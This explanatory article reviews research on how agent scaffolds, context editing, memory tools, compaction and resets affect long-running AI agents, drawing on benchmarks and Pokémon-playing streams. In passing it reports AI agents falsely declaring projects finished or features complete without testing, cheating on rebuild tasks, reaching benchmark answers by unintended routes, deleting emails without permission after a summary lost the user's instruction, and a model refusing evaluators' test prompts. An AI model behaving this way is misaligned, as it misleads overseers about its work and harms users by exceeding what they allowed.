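Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested agents on longer tasks, each a chain of 20 coding requests that build on the code the agent left behind. They moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to Codex, OpenHands-SDK and a scaffold called pi. None of the twelve moves raised the number of completed chains, and five clearly lowered it. Three of those five involved GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weights model, which completed 32 of 58 chains in mini-SWE-agent, 24 in pi, 22 in OpenHands-SDK and 15 in Codex.

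Outside feedback helped where a new scaffold did not. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a request had failed a hidden test and allowed one round of repair, average completion across ten models rose from 51% to 59%. A scaffold can pass on this kind of feedback, but it needs a reliable check to produce it.

### Why some effects are large and others vanish

Most of the large effects come from one scaffold doing badly rather than one doing unusually well. The leaderboard team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, likely because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points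 on the 45 hard tasks, so it is not a poor scaffold in general.

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffold. Figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, are consistent with this. Across scaffolds, GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8%, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the survey pools the two Claude models and uses scores from different sources.

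A more controlled test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), found the opposite. It compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, although Starace had predicted before collecting data that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The scaffolds with a separate planning step did best.

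This result is also complicated, because the plain ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two and a software defect stopped many of the Claude runs. Counting the affected attempts as failures narrows the 28-point gap to 14 points, but widens the gap on the easier questions from 3 points to 13.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so a scaffold that makes the model plan first may supply planning the model would otherwise do itself. Liu and Han saw a hint of this when they turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model lost 11 points in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold but lost no points in Claude Code or OpenCode.

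Task type probably matters, but it cannot fully explain why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench and not on METR's tasks. The agents worked without a user in both. A more obvious difference is the scaffold Claude Code was compared with. METR's ReAct lets the model choose its approach, whereas CORE-Agent has prompts written for reproducing papers.

The leaderboard team also hypothesizes that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Such training can make a model dependent on a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points in another. But Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on the 45 hard tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed slightly fewer chains in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. When tuning does produce a gain, the gain depends on the post-training and the scaffold together.

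For coding tasks, replacing one competent scaffold with another seems to change success rates by a few points at most, apart from particular mismatches. Better general-purpose scaffolds are therefore unlikely to account for most of the growth in time horizons. There is less evidence for work lasting days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave agents six days for a research project, judges capable open-source scaffolds to be within the margin of error of one another on long tasks. However, its own scaffold had a bug, and the fix involved resetting the session, so the agent lost accumulated context each time. Two-thirds of the people surveyed for the study said that scaffold limitations might explain a failed run.

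## What context editing, memory tools and compaction add to a fixed model

Comparing whole scaffolds can hide the effect of a single feature. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and OpenCode all rely mostly on some form of summary when the context window is nearly full. Moving a model from one to another is therefore a poor test of what summarizing contributes.

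Five features deal with runs that are too long for the context window. The token counts in the table are the defaults for Anthropic's interface, according to He.

| Remedy | What sets it off | What the model still sees | Can it get the rest back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context editing | 100,000 tokens | Every message and tool call, but only the last three tool results | Yes, if calling the tool again gives the same result |
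| Memory tool | The model decides to write a note | Everything, since the tool removes nothing | Notes survive word for word, but anything left out of them can still be lost |
| Compaction | 150,000 tokens | A summary | Only from files or a saved copy of the history |
| Context reset | A rule in the scaffold, such as the end of a session | The task and a handover note | Only from files or a saved copy of the history |
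| Session log | Nothing, since the scaffold records every event | Whatever the other remedies leave | Yes, by requesting the old events |

### The remedies in one run

Suppose an agent has a 200,000-token window and each step adds 5,000 tokens: 500 for the model's comments and tool call, and 4,500 for the tool's result. If nothing frees up space, the window is full after 40 steps and the run stops.

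Context editing first runs at step 20, when the token count reaches 100,000. It replaces the 17 oldest tool results with short placeholders, which frees about 76,500 tokens. All 20 tool calls and the model's comments stay in the context. If the scaffold saves this shortened record, the count reaches 100,000 again at step 36, and context editing clears more results. The calls and comments are never cleared, so they keep growing by 500 tokens a step and would fill the window at around step 370. That is about nine times as long as the run lasted without context editing.

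Clearing needs no extra call to the model, but it can still cost money. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text cached from an earlier call, and editing an early part of the record makes the cached copy unusable from that point on. Developers can set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time so that clearing is worth the cost.

The memory tool lets a model save notes outside its context, but it doesn't free space in the context. Suppose a test fails at step 12 and the model writes the test's name and the error to a file. Clearing removes the original error message at step 20, but the model can open its note at step 50 or in a new session next week. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction telling the model to check the memory folder before doing anything else and to expect a reset at any moment. In He's demonstration with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent did a follow-up task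 on eight long documents. With notes from an earlier session, it read only four of them, and its context peaked at about 173,000 tokens, compared with 334,000 without the notes. The demonstration included only one run with notes and one without, and the earlier session had left thorough notes.

With compaction alone, the model first summarizes its context at step 30. If the summary takes 3,000 tokens, compaction runs again every 30 steps, and by step 300 any surviving fact from step 1 has passed through ten summaries. With context editing also on, clearing removes most of the tokens that would otherwise build up, so the first summary comes only at around step 270.

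In He's demonstration, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced documents totalling about 329,000. It contained all three of the main facts she checked for and none of three obscure figures from the appendices. The check was rough because it only searched the summary for strings such as "18". Developers can write their own summary prompt, but this gives them limited control. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that, in tests of four models, summaries stayed about the same length regardless of the prompt or the amount of history, so a longer history has to lose more information.

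A context reset looks similar but starts a new agent. The scaffold might stop the run at step 36, when the window is 90% full, and start again with the task and a 2,000-token handover note. Compaction lets the same agent continue with a shortened history, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early with it, so Anthropic chose resets. These used more tokens, added delay and made the scaffold more complicated. The handover note also has to include everything the new agent needs that isn't in a file.

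A session log makes these losses reversible. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log stored outside both the model's context and the program running the loop. The scaffold adds every event to the log and never rewrites old ones. The getEvents() function returns any stretch of the log, so at step 60 the model could fetch steps 11 to 13 and reread the exact error, using 15,000 tokens. The log also survives a crash, whereas in Anthropic's earlier design the whole session was lost if its container failed.

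In an example given with Martin's talk, a test fails because a function returned the wrong kind of empty value, but the summary records only that the tests ran. The log is useful here because it still has the details. However, the model will check the log only if something indicates that details are missing, and nothing in a summary like this one does.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic launched context editing and the memory tool together in September 2025, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29% over the baseline, and that both together improved it by 39%. If these are relative gains, adding the memory tool to context editing improved the result by about 8% (1.39/1.29). The announcement doesn't give the scores behind the percentages or the number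 of tasks. It also doesn't include a result for the memory tool alone, so we can't tell whether either feature makes the other more effective.

In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84%. Most of a saving like this comes from not resending old results. Over 100 steps, the example run above would send the model about 24.8 million tokens without clearing, if the context window could hold the full history, and about 6.4 million with clearing, a reduction of 74%. The cost would probably fall by a smaller percentage because cached text is much cheaper to resend.

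Anthropic adds that context editing let agents finish jobs in this test that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out. That is a real benefit, but the baseline agent stops when its window is full, so any method that let it continue would look good by comparison.

Anthropic has since published two results with actual scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, a memory folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%. On BrowseComp, which tests web browsing, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter the output of its own tools. The model does this by writing a short program that calls the tools and passes only the relevant part of their output into the context. A thousand-row table might then enter the context as a single number, leaving less to clear later.

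The second gain is larger, at 16.3 points against 6.8, but the two were measured with different models and on different tests. Part of the second gain may also come from greater accuracy, since a program can search or add up a long table more reliably than a model can by reading it.

### A scaffold for coding over many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes how the company combined several of these ideas in November 2025 for programming jobs too long for one context window. The first session gets a different prompt from the rest and creates a progress file, a Git version-control repository, a list of features to build, and a script that starts the development environment. Every later session starts with an empty context, reads the progress file and the Git history, and adds to the work step by step.

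The feature list is the most carefully protected part. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Seven Mental's summary of the post, the list has more than 200 entries, and the agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes its test. The agent checks each feature in a browser and commits its work to Git at the end of the session. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, reports that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

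These rules address particular failures, three of which ericfode lists in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on the same post. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later agents saw that much of the work was already there and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. The long list makes it hard to declare the project finished too soon, and the commits give the next session a working version to go back to.

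Anthropic later wrote that this scaffold and a related one for web design raised Claude's performance "well above baseline", but gave no figure. It isn't clear which parts caused the improvement. An engineer who built a successor tried cutting it back drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then began removing one part at a time.

### Independent tests from 2026

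Most of these gains were reported by the company that sells the features. Two academic papers from October 2026 provide a check on those reports, and they suggest that having a good method for shortening the history matters much more than which good method is used.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for uses such as messaging and shopping. The agent did each task three times with each method.

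| What happens to the history | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 84.1% | 12.1 |
| Summarized with a standard prompt | 76.8% | 18.6 |
| Selected tool calls and results kept word for word | 74.8% | 22.4 |
| Oldest text dropped | 53.2% | 30.0 |

Summarizing beat dropping the oldest text by nearly 24 points with the same model, but did worse than keeping everything. *Vending-Bench* dropped the oldest text, so a better method might have helped some of its agents, although they also had tools for keeping notes. Min and Chen had to set an artificially small limit to trigger compaction, because their full histories peaked at only about 12,500 tokens on average, which any current model can hold. Their result is a good measure of how much a summary loses, but not of how much it helps when the full history won't fit.

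Salle and colleagues tested much longer runs, keeping OpenCode as the scaffold and changing only the compaction method. The tasks were to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch and train small language models. When compaction triggered at 160,000 tokens, no method did better than letting the model write its own summary.

Adding the clearing of old tool results to summarizing made little difference on the paper tasks. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 29%, because the agents in the new test already had summaries. Search tasks may also produce more large blocks of text that the agent never needs again.

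The researchers also tried saving the full history to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it, which is close to a session log. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the paper tasks as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries more cheaply, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

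Summarizing more often lowered the score only for GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model. It scored 0.38 on the paper tasks when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. Each of the two newer models scored about the same at every setting.

The study covers only three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs of each, so it could easily miss a gain of a few points. Its agents also kept their work in files, which they could reread after a summary. Salle and colleagues think this is why the method mattered so little, and call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". A long negotiation by email might give a different result.

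An agent that saves its progress to disk gains most from being able to continue after its context window fills. A scaffold that already writes decent summaries seems to have little to gain from switching to another method. If so, these features could explain a jump in run length when developers first adopted them, but not a steady rise over several years.

### When the agent trusts a false note

Notes and summaries are useful only if the agent relies on them, so a wrong one can mislead it. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes a simple scaffold that shows the model a screenshot and its own notes on every turn. In an early run, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and acted on that instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. In the current prompt, qingze tells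 the model that its notes are its own past guesses and that it should test any claim that the game is frozen.

The same thing can happen across separate runs. Martin reports that in another Pokémon test, Claude saved a wrong note about its location and then fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs that used the saved memory. In a log, this failure shows up as one action repeated while the latest results contradict the note that led to it.

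Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a remedy called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises the memory outside the run. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it can read up to 100 sessions and leaves the original memory intact, so a bad revision can be undone. Martin says dreaming corrected the location note and the agent then avoided the trapdoor, though he calls the example anecdotal.

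Summaries can introduce false information. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The model writing the summary then has to guess what to do next, and the agent reading it can't tell these guesses from things that happened. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

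Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. The tool results didn't support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. Successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, so this count doesn't prove that the entries caused the failures. Removing unsupported entries is a better test. When Min and Chen did this automatically, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. False entries seem to cause some failures, but probably not most of them.

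### When a summary drops an instruction

A summary can also leave out something the user said. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this after reports of a real incident in which an agent deleted emails. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarized it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not give permission to delete anything.

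The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so most of the harm came from losing the instruction, but not all of it.

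Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 instructions survived the next summary. The 17% figure comes mostly from small open models, and many of the test histories were unrelated conversations joined together, in which a single instruction near the start is easy to overlook.

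The losses also varied by type of instruction. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by looking at the half-finished program, but it can't learn from the program that the user wanted to approve each change.

Repeated summaries make this worse. The rebuilt-program tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not going online. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Losing a rule did not start the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first summary.

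A benchmark score may not reveal that a summary has dropped the user's instructions, because an agent can finish the task while ignoring how the user wanted it done. You can find these omissions by comparing each summary with the user's messages. A scaffold can prevent some of them by never summarizing the first prompt, as Min and Chen's did, but this doesn't protect anything the user says later. Wang and colleagues instead extract the user's instructions and attach them to every summary, which kept more than 90% of the instructions without changing the model.

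### When the agent repeats its work

The evidence that agents redo work after a summary is less direct. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's coding scaffold, lists duplicated work among the problems that arose when agents lost their memory between sessions, but gives no example. In Min and Chen's tests, agents with summaries needed 18.6 steps per task instead of 12.1. They may have spent some of the extra steps finding things out again and others following a bad plan, but the averages don't separate the two.

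Counting identical tool calls would help detect lost context. An agent that opens the same file twice, with no change to the file in between, has probably lost what it read the first time. Repeated calls aren't always a fault, though, because context editing relies on the agent fetching old results again when it needs them. In He's demonstration, the agent read eight documents both with and without clearing, so clearing added no repeat reads. The agent had taken notes on the first four documents before clearing removed their text.

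## Comparing models with the scaffold held fixed

When researchers swap the model and keep the scaffold, any lasting change in the score comes from the new model or from how well it suits that scaffold. The same setting can affect one model and not another. In Salle and colleagues' tests, frequent summaries hurt GPT-5.3-Codex but not GPT-5.4.

Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes pretraining on data up to May 2025, then "substantial post-training" that included reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Either stage may account for the model's gains over Opus 4.5.

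### How much of the difference comes from the model

Public leaderboards contain many pairings of models and scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used them to estimate how much each contributes. In simplified form, an agent's chance *p* of solving a task follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + γ + δ − b,

where μ is the model's contribution, γ is the scaffold's, δ is whatever is peculiar to that pairing, and *b* is the difficulty of the task. If μ varies a lot between models and γ varies little between scaffolds, the choice of model explains most of the differences in ability.

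In the 35 runs of SWE-bench Verified where models and scaffolds overlapped, models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 54% to 93% for the model's share. Across all 166 runs, the shares were 53% for models and 38% for scaffolds, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects are hard to separate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with much more overlap, models accounted for 91%, scaffolds for 5% and the pairing for 4%.

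These shares depend on which models are in the data. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years of rapid progress. If the models on the leaderboard were equally strong, scaffolds would account for most of the variance. Teams also chose their models and scaffolds together, so Bulut doesn't treat the effects as causal. Most of these tasks are far shorter than running a vending machine for a year.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes a more direct measure of steadiness. Anthropic ran its models in one internal scaffold on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office, shopping and data tasks, with three attempts at each task.

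| Model | Average success | Solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 61.7% | 58.3% |

From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, average success rose by only 1.8 points, but the share of tasks solved every time rose by 10.2 points. Some of the second gain may be luck, since Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, solved 55.6% of tasks every time. The tasks take about 20 turns on average, so the table shows consistency across repeated attempts, not over a long run.

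### One compaction set-up, three models

The clearest example of a comparison over long runs comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic gave its models the same tools for searching, opening pages and running code. Whenever the context reached 50,000 tokens, the model summarized it and continued. It could do this many times before it reached a limit on total tokens and had to answer. Anthropic told the model the limit in advance and varied it up to 10 million tokens.

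Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% at every limit. Opus 4.5 rose to 68% as the limit grew, and Opus 4.6 reached 83.73%, after Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes and marked them wrong. Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both used the same number of tokens on average, so its lead doesn't come from using more tokens.

A larger limit is useful here only because compaction lets the agent keep working after its context fills. It did not help Sonnet 4.5 but helped the two Opus models a great deal. As in the earlier two-by-two table, the scaffold's value depends on the model, so a developer who tested only one model would conclude that support for longer runs was useless (Sonnet 4.5) or essential (Opus 4.6).

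A stronger model's score also depends on the scaffold. In Anthropic's earlier test without output filtering, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3%, barely above Sonnet 4.5's score in the fuller set-up. Other settings, such as the token limit, may also have differed between the two tests, but Opus 4.6 clearly didn't reach 84% in every scaffold.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, because each model did its own searching as well as writing its own summaries, and better searching could produce the same pattern. When Salle and colleagues had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for Opus 4.6, Opus's results hardly changed, which suggests that better summaries don't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4.5 may also have answered too soon to use the larger budget. Swapping summaries between Sonnet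 4.5 and Opus 4.6 partway through a question would help separate these possibilities.

Sonnet and Opus are also different product lines, so the models that scored 43% and 68% differ in more than generation. Anthropic reports 82.07% for the later Sonnet 4.6, but with several agents working together, so that score isn't comparable with the others. Within the Opus line, the score rises 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

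### Resets and instructions that newer models didn't need

Anthropic argues that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Its main example is the context resets described earlier. Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it tended to finish early near the context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety", but Opus 4.5 didn't show this tendency in the same scaffold.

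AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), an account of a talk by two Anthropic employees, reports that the leftover resets were now adding delay and sometimes discarding cached context by mistake.

Because the scaffold hadn't changed, the difference must come from the model. Stopping early with space left looks more like a habit than a missing skill, so post-training is the more likely cause, but this is a guess. Anthropic's accounts also don't include figures for how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much the resets helped.

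The next model, Opus 4.6, made another part unnecessary. An Anthropic engineer's scaffold for writing whole applications had the agent work in "sprints", one feature at a time. Anthropic reports that when the engineer removed the sprints, the agent with Opus 4.6 still worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. This was one run, and there was no matching run of Opus 4.5 without sprints.

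The instructions in Claude Code have also shrunk. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the team had cut the system prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Older models still get the full version. Shihipar said the examples in the old prompt had held newer models back because the models were more creative than the examples. Lists of prohibitions caused trouble when they conflicted with the user's request.

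The 80% figure measures how much text was removed, not how much performance improved. The team tested the change, but the interview includes no scores. Because of the change, older and newer models in Claude Code now receive different prompts, so comparing them there no longer holds the scaffold fixed, even though the product has the same name.

### File memory in Slay the Spire

Newer models allow some parts of a scaffold to be removed, and they can also get more out of the parts that remain. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reports a test on Slay the Spire, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Giving the model files for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

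The first result is more useful because it compares the gain from the same memory feature in two models. But the announcement gives no scores. "Three times" could mean a gain of 3 points against 1 or 30 against 10, which would support very different conclusions about how much memory matters. The second result doesn't isolate the effect of memory, since a better player would get further even without notes.

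An independent account, ndwang's *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), describes an Opus agent that made poor use of the same kind of tool, a knowledge base for the game. The agent misjudged when an effect called doom would kill enemies and sometimes expressed confusion about it, but it never recorded the confusion or set up a test to resolve it.

The same agent played noticeably better as the Ironclad, a character carried over from the first game. The training data probably included years of online discussion of that character, so this may be weak evidence that pretraining helps. But the Ironclad's rules are also simpler, which alone could explain the improvement.

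### How swapping models can mislead

A test of one model may include work done by another. Fable 5's safeguards route some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

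The result also depends on which scaffold is held fixed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on simulated customer service, with 15 tasks for each pairing of model and scaffold. One scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from one task to three, which is weak evidence by itself. In Bulut's larger dataset, changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in 2 of 15 comparisons, both times with small gaps.

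A scaffold can change how a model approaches a task as well as how well it performs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, found that Opus 4.5 read images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. Comparing models in Claude Code would therefore test a different way of solving the tasks than comparing them in CORE-Agent.

Hobbyists often change the model and the scaffold at the same time. In *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, derekjames describes adjusting a scaffold one evening and finding the next morning that Opus 5 had become the first model to finish the dungeon. Rerunning Fable 5 with the same adjustments would show whether they were responsible.

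A newer model does not always score higher. In Andon Labs' own scaffold for *Vending-Bench 2*, Anthropic reports final balances of $8,018 for Opus 4.6, $5,787 for Opus 4.8 and $5,680 for Fable 5. These results are some evidence against Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length of the task. But the balance also depends on bargaining, so a model that deals more honestly with suppliers could earn less even if it is just as steady.

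### Whether scaffolds shrink or move

The engineer who removed the resets and the sprints thinks the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves, because people give better models harder work that needs new kinds of support.

His own scaffold partly supports this. He kept a planning agent because without it the builder attempted a less ambitious program. He also kept an agent that tested the finished work. Tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably alone didn't need the tester, but in the music program it found a record button that captured no sound. Better models had raised the level of difficulty at which testing became worthwhile.

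The multi-agent results on BrowseComp are a stronger test, since they come with scores.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |

The gain from using several agents grew with each model listed, even though fewer wrong answers were left to fix. They eliminated about 17% of Opus 4.6's errors and 44% of Mythos 5's. Better scaffolds may explain part of the increase, because Anthropic tried new ways of organizing the agents with Mythos 5. More tokens may also have helped. A team of ten agents limited to a million tokens each beat a single agent limited to ten million by 4.2 points, but the team and the single agent may not have used the same number of tokens.

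The Decoder reports that agents from AgenticSTS, a project by Alaya Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others, won at Slay the Spire 2 after the researchers replaced the growing chat log with a fixed set of organized information for each decision. Frontier models had repeatedly failed at the game. A better scaffold can therefore still make a large difference on a long task that models handle badly on their own.

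These cases suggest that scaffolds shift to different functions rather than disappear. The parts that engineers removed, such as resets, sprints and long lists of examples, made up for particular weaknesses in the models. Memory, compaction and teams of agents extend what a model can do, and in Anthropic's tests the stronger models gained more from them. A scaffold can become simpler and still do more to lengthen a run, but only if the model can use what it provides.

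## Pokémon-playing agents as natural experiments

Since early 2025, developers have streamed Claude, Gemini and GPT models playing old Pokémon games, in some cases for months at a time. Both the models and their scaffolds changed during this period, so the streams serve as natural experiments, in which events rather than a researcher vary the factor being studied. They are poorly controlled, but a playthrough can take more than 100,000 steps, far more than most benchmark runs.

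### Why a playthrough tests coherence

In the original games, the player explores a region of towns and caves, trains captured creatures to fight, and earns a badge from each of eight gym leaders before facing the champion. A person needs about 25 hours, by qingze's estimate. Few steps are difficult on their own, but many depend on something the player saw or did long before. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pokémon Red, where guards block the way into Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city.

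An agent that misses such a detail can still recover thousands of steps later if it kept good records. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), a post that Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend of his mostly wrote, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 left a set of gold teeth in the Safari Zone, although the player has to trade them for the ability to push boulders. When the agent finally needed that ability, it used its notes to return quickly to the right place.

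Losing a fight sends the player back to a healing centre instead of ending the game, so a confused agent can go in circles indefinitely. In spring 2025, the agent on the Claude stream kept entering a cave, getting stuck, digging its way out and starting again. It did this more than 100 times, according to *Research Notes* (2025), a post by an anonymous experimenter.

However, an agent can get stuck without losing track of its goal. The models of early 2025 could barely make out the screen, so an agent might fail to climb a staircase because it couldn't see it.

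### What the scaffolds supply

The games run in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and the scaffold can read the game's working memory directly. It can then give the model the player's exact position, the team's health and the walkable squares as text. A scaffold may also supply a map, a path-finding tool, notes that remain available when the context fills, and a critic, which is a second call to a model that reads the recent actions and points out mistakes.

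David Hershey of Anthropic runs the Claude stream, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, runs the Gemini one. The table shows roughly what each stream had in mid-2025. It combines a comparison from *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) with details from the anonymous post and Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

| | Claude stream | Gemini stream | GPT stream |
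|---|---|---|---|
| Read from game memory | Location, walkable squares, team | Location, walkable squares, objects, team | Location, team, money, tile colours |
| Map | Walkable squares coloured on the screenshot | Text map that fills in as the agent explores | Map the model builds itself |
| Path-finding | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Second Gemini that plans a route | None listed |
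| Notes | Files and summaries | Summary about every 100 actions | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Critic | Second Claude | Second Gemini, every 25 turns | Varied |

Karten and colleagues also list a notepad for Gemini, but in June 2025 Zhang's page still listed note-taking as a future idea, so the agent that finished Pokémon Blue probably had no notepad. All three scaffolds paused the game while the model was thinking.

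Gemini got most of its information about the game from text that the scaffold extracted from the game's memory. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, says that Zhang removed the images completely at one point and Gemini played about as well without them.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Claude and Gemini were both streamed playing nearly identical Pokémon games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym in Pokémon Red, then stalled. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May. From these results, Gemini appeared to be much better at long tasks.

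Gemini's playthrough that ended on 2 May took 813 hours, and Zhang kept changing the scaffold during it as difficulties arose. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes a line from his page in April, "the framework continues to evolve". He then started a new run and kept the scaffold unchanged, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, usually quoted as 406.

The 406-hour run therefore had no changes partway through, but Gemini still had more help than Claude. Zhang had also designed parts of its scaffold after watching Gemini fail, including a separate Gemini instance for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave. He says the only specific hint he gave Gemini was to speak to a certain character twice to get a key.

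The improved scaffold probably explains much of the drop from 813 hours to 406.5, but the two runs don't isolate its effect, because the later run also used a newer preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the agent took a different route through part of the game.

Zhang warned viewers that "you can't really make direct comparisons" with Claude because the two models had different tools and received different information. He also asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

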